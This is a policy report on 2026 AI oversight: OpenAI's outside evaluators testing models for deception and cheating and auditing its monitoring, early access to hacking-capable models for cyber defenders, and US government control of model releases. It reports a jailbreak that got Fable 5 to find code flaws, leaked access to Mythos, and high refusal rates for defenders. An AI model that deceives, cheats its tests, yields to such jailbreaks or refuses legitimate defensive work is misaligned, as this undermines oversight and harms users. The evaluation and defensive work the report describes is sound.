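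METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will see samples of the model's work, checkpoints from the run and records from the systems that watch for misbehaviour. Within those limits, METR can set its own priorities. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include a period for "responsible disclosure". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in September that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them.

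METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents such as the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than this, so METR may learn a lot about one training run but much less about how OpenAI behaves when something goes wrong.

Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in its models. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is for internal use only. They can also read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts and some of OpenAI's safety documents. Transluce controls what it writes, but OpenAI can ask for redactions. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models, which get the least outside scrutiny.

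Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training and find and correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI promises it "deep access" to internal models and systems but does not specify in the announcements what this includes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. It could make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less of a check on the company than the other three agreements do.

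### How independent the evaluators are

Mother Jones argues that an independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI control so much of what evaluators examine, or set different terms for each evaluator. The published terms support some parts of this objection better than others.

At least two of the four evaluators limit the payment they take from AI companies. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though it does accept free use of companies' models. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

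The power to choose evaluators is more worrying. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, so some screening is hard to avoid. But a company could also use screening to keep out critics, and outsiders would struggle to tell if it did.

OpenAI can also limit an evaluator's access without ending the agreement. Transluce may ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations also intend to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence release decisions, but they haven't settled its terms. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for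 the second, which is an awkward position even if OpenAI never takes advantage of it.

The restrictions on talking to staff are the most serious. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, NPR reports, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger therefore can't quietly tell the evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees help evaluators find what they have missed.

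OpenAI replied that such evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. This is better than a flat ban, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to stay anonymous.

OpenAI's staff may become even more cautious because the company recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. All three said that the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. The three have an obvious grievance, but the restrictions they describe also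 appear in what OpenAI and the evaluators have published.

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

METR's agreement with Anthropic covers the company's safety practices and addresses most of the objections about publication and access to staff. But METR still partly depends on Anthropic, which chose it as the evaluator and offered the access voluntarily, and could presumably withdraw that access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, although a bank can't remove these inspectors.

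## Early access for selected companies and cyber defenders

In 2026, developers most wanted early-access partners to use new models for security work. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave their best hacking models first to organisations that maintain or protect important software. They hoped these organisations would repair flaws before criminals or hostile states could find them.

### The case for giving defenders a head start

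The argument for early access for defenders is that a new model can find software flaws that people have missed for years, and attackers will soon have a model just as good. Until they do, defenders can use theirs to find and repair flaws, which leaves fewer for attackers to use. Willison (2026) accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI made much the same case in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

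Policy researchers coined the term "differential access" for this strategy in 2025, and have since written about both companies' programmes for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In their scheme, a developer chooses one of three policies based on how dangerous the model's hacking skills are. It promotes a low-risk model to as many defenders as possible, sometimes by publishing the weights. It manages access to a riskier model so that vetted defenders can do more with it than the public can. It denies access by default to a model that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state, with exceptions for a few defenders.

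The scheme assesses risk using the UK AI Security Institute's scale of hacking skill, which runs from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state). A model that scores 2 in one area of hacking and 5 in another counts as a 5.

The scheme ranks defenders by how safely and effectively they could use the model and by how much other people depend on them. The makers of operating systems rank high on both counts. A water company or hospital is just as critical but may have hardly any security staff, so a developer might help it more by giving the model to the firms that supply or protect it. The scheme also includes a warning against being too strict, because defenders who have never used anything like the model will be badly prepared if attackers steal it or build one as capable.

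### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the launch. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to scan their own code and open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

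Anthropic has described only in broad terms how it chose partners. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The June expansion added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, which had been scarce in the first group. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't check how well they fit these criteria. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among the new members.

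According to Anthropic's post, the company was adding about 150 members to roughly 50 initial partners, for a total of about 200. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) gives the total, while other press reports give only the 150 additions. New members first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, so fewer than 200 may have been using the model that week.

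It isn't always obvious who counts as a defender. Axios reported in April that the US National Security Agency, which both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, was using Mythos. The same month, Anthropic refused a request for access from a member of a Chinese think tank. Chinese hospitals and power companies also have software to protect, but Anthropic had presented Glasswing as a way to help the United States and its allies stay ahead.

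### How unusual the model was

Anthropic supported its claims about Mythos Preview with examples. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

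Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provided evidence from outside the company when it announced, two weeks after the launch, that it had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. The security technologist Bruce Schneier points out in *Entries Tagged "patching"* that attackers can never use those flaws again in an updated browser.

Critics accept that Mythos can find flaws but doubt that it is much better at this than other models. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) flatly rejects the common view that it is. In one independent test, eight open models were given one of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted, and all eight identified it, including a tiny model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a piece of a word). This result counts less against Mythos if the models had to search only a short passage of code, since spotting a flaw there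 is far easier than finding it in a whole operating system.

Another critic looked at Anthropic's test of whether Mythos could turn Firefox flaws into working attacks. Mythos took full control in 72.4% of attempts, but the target was an imitation of Firefox that had weaker protections, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found the flaws. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, and without them the rate fell below 5%. This criticism weakens the claim about writing attacks more than the claim about finding flaws, and it doesn't affect Mozilla's 271 repairs. The UK's AI Security Institute ranked Mythos first in a simulated network attack, ahead of Opus 4.6.

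The dispute matters because the case for restricting access depends on Mythos being more capable than the models attackers can already use. If cheap open models can do most of what Mythos does, attackers already have most of its abilities, and the restriction mainly slows down defenders outside the programme. Mythos appears to have a real but uneven lead, which would justify a short head start for programme members better than a long one.

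### How soon attackers catch up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that most assessments put China slightly less than a year from having similar models, if it doesn't have them already. These estimates are informed guesses, because nobody can observe a rival's unreleased models.

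The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that controlled access may gain time but is unlikely to last or to be enough by itself. Developers who restrict their models mostly agree, which is why they say the time should be used quickly.

There was little sign in early 2026 that attackers had caught up. In Open Source Security's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, explained that the number of newly catalogued flaws rose considerably in the first half of the year, but the number that attackers exploited wasn't growing. He took this as a sign that people had exaggerated the danger. Effective restrictions would also explain the pattern, and six months of data can't settle which explanation is right.

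### Repairs lag behind discoveries

Defenders have been much slower to repair flaws than to find them. Anthropic said Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May. ThreatCluster's *Claude Mythos Unleashes Vulnerability Discovery Bottleneck* cites Garrity, who reported in September that about 10% of the flaws had reached the disclosure stage and less than 1% had a fix.

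The two sets of figures probably describe different flaws. The partners found their 10,000 by scanning their own code. Garrity's percentages closely match those for Anthropic's separate list of flaws its models have found in open-source software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that this list had more than 23,000 flaws when Garrity studied it. His finding therefore doesn't show that partners left 99% of their 10,000 flaws unrepaired. Companies rarely announce such repairs, and no public count covers them all.

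The open-source list has grown since September. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which on 2 November stood as follows:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

By then maintainers had been told of 13% of the possible flaws. They had fixed 1.7% of all the possible flaws, or 12% of those reported to them. These figures are somewhat better than Garrity's but of the same order of magnitude. The totals cover other Claude models as well as Mythos, and go back to November 2025.

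Most of the delay comes from work done by people. An outside firm must reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, must then understand the report and change the code without breaking something else. Anthropic calls this work the bottleneck. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sends them the most serious-looking ones first, so the other 31,590 may include more false alarms. Garrity also found that the model rated about 90% of the flaws it found as high severity, while maintainers gave about 60% that rating.

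Anthropic has sped up reporting partly by sending 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without the outside review, and it warns that these may contain false positives. Some maintainers ask for unreviewed findings, but for others this shifts the checking from a paid firm to a volunteer. In October Anthropic also launched a free scanning service for open-source projects that opt in, which also sends reports without human review.

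A developer can help more by supplying the repair along with the report. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Cyber model worked through 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays two accounts of this work. According to CyberScoop, the model wrote attacks for 948 vulnerabilities, and maintainers have patched them all. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI prepared patches for 948 potential issues for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. If the first account is right, maintainers can keep up when a company pays for most of the work. If the second is right, it is unclear how many of the patches maintainers accepted.

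R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* treats the repair problem as an objection to restricted access in general, arguing that finding and patching flaws matters more than deciding who gets the best tools. Developers can do both, but the figures support R Street's priorities. Giving another hundred organisations a model that finds flaws won't help much if the same maintainers have to fix all the flaws.

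### Whether the head start has lowered harm

Fixing a flaw reduces harm only if someone would otherwise have exploited it. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, which was about the same as the rate for all flaws. They had exploited one of the 126 flaws reported by Anthropic that had entries in the main public catalogue.

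If attackers would have used 1.3% of the 629 open-source flaws that maintainers have fixed, the repairs prevented attacks through about eight of them:

629 × 0.013 ≈ 8

Even one flaw in widely used software can cost billions, so eight could be well worth the effort. The 1.3% rate also dates from when few attackers had models like Mythos, and it could rise as more of them get such models. But counting discoveries is a poor way to measure the benefit, because a count of 10,000 or 38,000 flaws includes a great many that no attacker would ever have used.

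The benefit may also wear off with each new model. In November OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, after Mozilla had fixed 271 that spring. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but the others were there when Mozilla searched with Mythos Preview, and an attacker with a later model could have found them. Defenders therefore seem to need early access to every major model, which makes the developers' choice of partners more important.

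### OpenAI's Daybreak programme and the current terms

OpenAI began with wider access than Anthropic. OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved people and organisations access to the company's general models with fewer refusals. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for hacking and testing defences. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part.

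OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra after safety tests showed it was the company's first model with critical hacking ability. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, Daybreak customers got it first, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The company planned to offer it next to a select group and to paying ChatGPT users. Defenders had a much shorter head start than with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the public. That head start relied less on restricting access to Astra and more on the model refusing dangerous requests from ordinary users. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, starting with Daybreak Red customers.

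Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 that passes risky requests to a weaker model. On 6 October it opened a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, and said Glasswing members would move to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out its rules in detail. OpenAI's rules come from its help pages on the tiers and the factors it weighs, and from *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026). In the comparison below, an exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack a system.

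| Tier | Who qualifies | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Identity, type of work, login security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house attack teams, up to 75 users each | As above, plus staff background checks, company devices and evidence of skill | Exploit writing and authorised break-in tests |
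| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, up to 25 users each | As above, plus an in-depth review with the US government | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organisations doing authorised security work | Identity, account security, intended use, value to others' security | Code review, malware analysis, finding flaws, testing fixes |
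| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved people and organisations doing advanced authorised testing | The same factors, with legal attestations | Models trained for hacking, including GPT-6 Cyber |

Both companies rely partly on what applicants tell them. Anthropic verifies identity itself and asks attack teams for evidence such as professional certificates or past test reports, but organisations attest to their own security controls, including background checks on staff. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days, which leaves little time to investigate them deeply. It bans some uses at every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

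The two Daybreak tiers differ greatly in how much advanced attack work they allow. In August OpenAI tested its models on requests for such work, such as getting past a login system. According to Shivam, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95%. The small gain from Blue gives some support to researchers who told TechCrunch that its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. However, OpenAI chose the requests, and Blue may help much more with ordinary defensive tasks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

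Anthropic had loosened its restrictions on Mythos models by the time it released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Seven months earlier, roughly 50 organisations had access to a Mythos model. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the new model as available to vetted organisations, but the programme's rules also let individuals apply, including open-source maintainers and people who look for security flaws in return for rewards. The model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the rates announced for Mythos Preview. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

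The public version, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. The public can now use almost everything Mythos 5.2 can do outside security and biology. The remaining access gap is therefore mainly in those two areas, and it will last as long as Anthropic keeps the safeguards in place and nobody gets around them.

### How the circle can leak

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a few members of a private Discord channel had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly used details from a recent data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert workers. They did not need to break into Anthropic's main systems or steal the model's weights.

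Adding partners makes such leaks more likely. Suppose that each partner has a 1% chance of letting in an outsider during a given period, and that these chances are independent. The probability of at least one leak is

with 50 partners: 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

with 200 partners: 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and a careful company can lower the risk. But a developer that quadruples its partners would have to cut the risk at each one to about a quarter to keep the overall risk the same. The water companies and hospitals that most need help are also likely to have the weakest security.

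Anthropic's current rules would limit the damage from stolen login details. Organisations must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December even the lowest tier will have to give up fixed keys. The higher tiers also require login methods that resist phishing. If an organisation exceeds its permitted number of users in Anthropic's developer console, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI added identity and account checks, along with more monitoring, when it launched GPT-6 Cyber. These measures deal well with outsiders who use someone else's access, but they do less about approved users who decide to misuse the model. The company has to detect that misuse from the users' requests.

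A list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous too, since an attacker who stole it wouldn't need the model to find them. Anthropic publishes only a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding until it can safely reveal more. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the flaw, but outsiders can later use it to check that Anthropic recorded the flaw when it said it did. Every partner with hundreds of unrepaired flaws still has to protect its own list.

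### Those left outside

Banks were among the first to notice the unequal access to Mythos. Within hours of the model's announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank executives together to warn them about it. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and several other large American banks, including Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, began testing Mythos at the officials' urging. European banks complained that they had no access, and the French company Mistral AI began developing its own model in response.

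Not all European officials sided with the banks. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access. This is compatible with the banks' complaint, because a bank can support restricting a dangerous model and still want access itself.

The banks' exposure depends on which software has the flaws. When a Glasswing partner repairs Linux or a browser, everyone who installs the update benefits, including banks in Frankfurt and Milan. But nobody in Glasswing would repair a European bank's own payment software, because only the bank has the code. An American competitor could search its own systems with Mythos, so the European bank would have been less prepared if attackers had got a similar model that summer.

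Smaller organisations have the same problem but less influence. Brett Goldstein argued in the New York Times that Mythos put individuals and small teams at a cybersecurity disadvantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two developers as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders get the best tools.

Anthropic responded to such concerns mainly by explaining why it couldn't move faster. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It promised to expand further outside the United States, and the June group already covered more than 15 countries. A European bank can now apply to the Cyber Verification Program like any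 other organisation. This answers much of the original complaint, but the banks that joined in April had a head start of about six months.

OpenAI responded by admitting more defenders from the beginning and relying on graduated safeguards. Legitimate defenders are therefore less likely to be left without any access, though those in Daybreak Blue may still have requests refused.

Researchers writing in Lawfare found no concrete plan in either approach for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. A small water company with access to Mythos would still need someone who can understand its findings and change a control system without cutting off the water. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the companies' programmes important but limited in scope, and want the US government to lead a larger effort.

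The companies have begun to pay for some of this help. OpenAI announced a $1 billion initiative to support security staff who protect infrastructure such as the power grid and water systems, and a partnership with Dragos, a specialist in industrial systems. Anthropic set up a smaller fund for organisations that help open-source maintainers, worth $35 million according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The fund provides Claude credits, which can help a project write patches but don't pay anyone to review them.

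## Governments deciding who gets access first

Until the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own early-access partners. By July, the US government had opposed one list of partners, forced two models off the market and asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of a third. Officials described most of their dealings with developers as voluntary. How voluntary each step was depends largely on what a company could expect to happen if it refused.

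### Pressure before the order

The government was itself an early user, as the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly had Claude Mythos Preview by April. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after contract talks broke down over limits the company wanted on military use of its models. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the department was looking for other suppliers. Even so, the NSA seems to have found Mythos too useful to go without.

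In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to another 70 organisations. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, officials were concerned about national security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. A shortage of computing power doesn't make a model dangerous, so officials were apparently also protecting the government's own access. Anthropic didn't say whether it would challenge the officials' authority to limit access. It is unclear how the two sides settled the matter, but on 2 June the company announced a larger expansion, to about 150 more organisations.

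Government testing was growing too. On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and had renegotiated its agreements with them. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with few or no safeguards.

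No law required these companies to sign, but Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the labs saw cooperation partly as a way to avoid harsher measures.

### What the June order provides

President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May in front of technology executives. He cancelled the event because he thought the text might get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, and signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. The earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners got it, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

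The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up the process. They first had to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director consults other officials, including the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and then decides whether a model is covered. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might not know how close its model is to the threshold.

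A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This period ends when the partners are due to get the model, not at public release as news reports usually say, so the public could wait more than 30 days. If officials had the model for the full 30 days and partners then had it for 13, as they did with GPT-5.6, the public would get it 43 days after the government.

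The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, with the stated aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's first group of Glasswing partners included few organisations of these kinds. The order doesn't specify who decides if a developer and the government disagree about a partner.

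All of this is voluntary on paper. The order contains no penalty for a developer that doesn't take part, and nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't cite that section as the basis for a licensing system, but they keep any powers they have under other laws.

The process also has gaps that would matter for AGI. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a system that was dangerous only in biology wouldn't qualify. The 30 days depend on a planned release to partners, so they wouldn't apply to a developer that kept a system for its own staff, as some researchers expect companies to do with their best models.

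The NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it could have a use for a flaw that everyone else would want fixed. The order calls for rules on how the government may use a model it receives, but leaves them to a framework that the agencies had yet to write. CAISI, by contrast, does not spy, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that it shares information about models' capabilities with the public.

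### The ban on foreign users

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to direct Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The directive applied to people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and giving a foreign national access inside the United States can count as an export.

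The directive let Americans keep using the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic therefore shut off both models for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, described it as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

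The letter gave no specific reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

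Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. However, *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that it later changed its safeguards to address the weakness, which researchers at Amazon had identified. This suggests that the weakness needed fixing, but not that it justified withdrawing a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Outsiders can't settle that question without the government's evidence.

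The US government and the UK's AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Anthropic had therefore cooperated in roughly the way the June order encouraged, but the US government still stopped the release. Other developers could reasonably conclude that giving officials early access wouldn't protect them from a later ban.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The letter didn't change the restrictions on Fable 5, so the more dangerous model returned first. Officials were evidently more comfortable letting a few known users have a model with weak safeguards than letting millions of unknown users have one with strong safeguards.

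The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. The new safeguards had a drawback for defenders, since Anthropic expected them to flag more harmless requests for routine coding and debugging, according to CyberScoop.

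Anthropic had to obey the directive. It negotiated its later concessions, but the government held a veto over its two best models at the time. The company had also filed confidentially to go public only weeks before, so a long interruption could have been very expensive. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

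According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick's final letter told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. The government had imposed a kind of licensing requirement on a frontier model for 18 days, weeks after an order that disclaimed any such plan. The two are legally compatible because the disclaimer applies only to its own section of the order, but a developer deciding whether to take part in the voluntary process would have noticed both.

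Anthropic still didn't have full control over which partners got access after the licence requirement ended. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 was at first available only to selected US organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about the other partners in its programme, including the foreign ones. It could now legally export the model to them, so waiting was formally its own decision.

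### GPT-5.6 and its approved partners

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's first letter. It had already shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and officials had asked it to start with a small group. About 20 partners got access.

Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing OpenAI's partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Wingrove and Metz wrote that the government had approved them, while Quartz (2026) called the result a "government-curated access list". OpenAI's wording could mean that officials merely received a list of names, or that OpenAI sent a list and left out anyone the government disliked.

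CAISI evaluated the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz reports that the model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity had attracted scrutiny. Officials were therefore already looking beyond the cyber capabilities that the June order covers. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

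OpenAI doesn't appear to have received a legal order like Anthropic's. But it had just seen the government remove a competitor's models from the market, and it depended on the same officials' goodwill. Its cooperation was voluntary in the sense that it could have launched the model anyway, but few companies in its position would have tried. It also had no agreed rules to cite, because the framework meant to govern such cases was still more than a month from completion.

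### The July dispute over approvals

In July, CNBC reported that the government was taking control of who could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its source said that a new programme called Gold Eagle would create a central body to decide which partners got access to new models (Quartz, 2026). Gold Eagle appears to be the cybersecurity "clearinghouse" that the June order had called for. But under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, a much narrower role than choosing who can use a model.

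A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* contrasts this denial with the ban on Anthropic's models and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. The denial also fits badly with Lutnick's post when he lifted the controls, which said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire.

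The official may have meant that no general rule required approval, which was true. CNBC's report and the official's denial could both be correct, because the report was mainly about who may use a model before release and the denial was about the release itself. The claim about Gold Eagle comes from one unnamed person, so it is weaker evidence than what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies confirmed.

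Google's experience looked more like the process described in the order. On 21 July it said it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, mentions no dispute over this model. But Google had by then seen how the government treated two of its rivals, so the absence of a reported dispute doesn't show that Google felt free to refuse.

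### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official confirmed this but wouldn't discuss the framework's contents. On 4 August the White House went over it with staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details.

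Some of the contents leaked within a day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials may have wanted flexibility, because a fixed definition could soon become outdated. But a developer can't tell from the definition alone whether its next model would qualify, and the benchmark that might settle this is classified.

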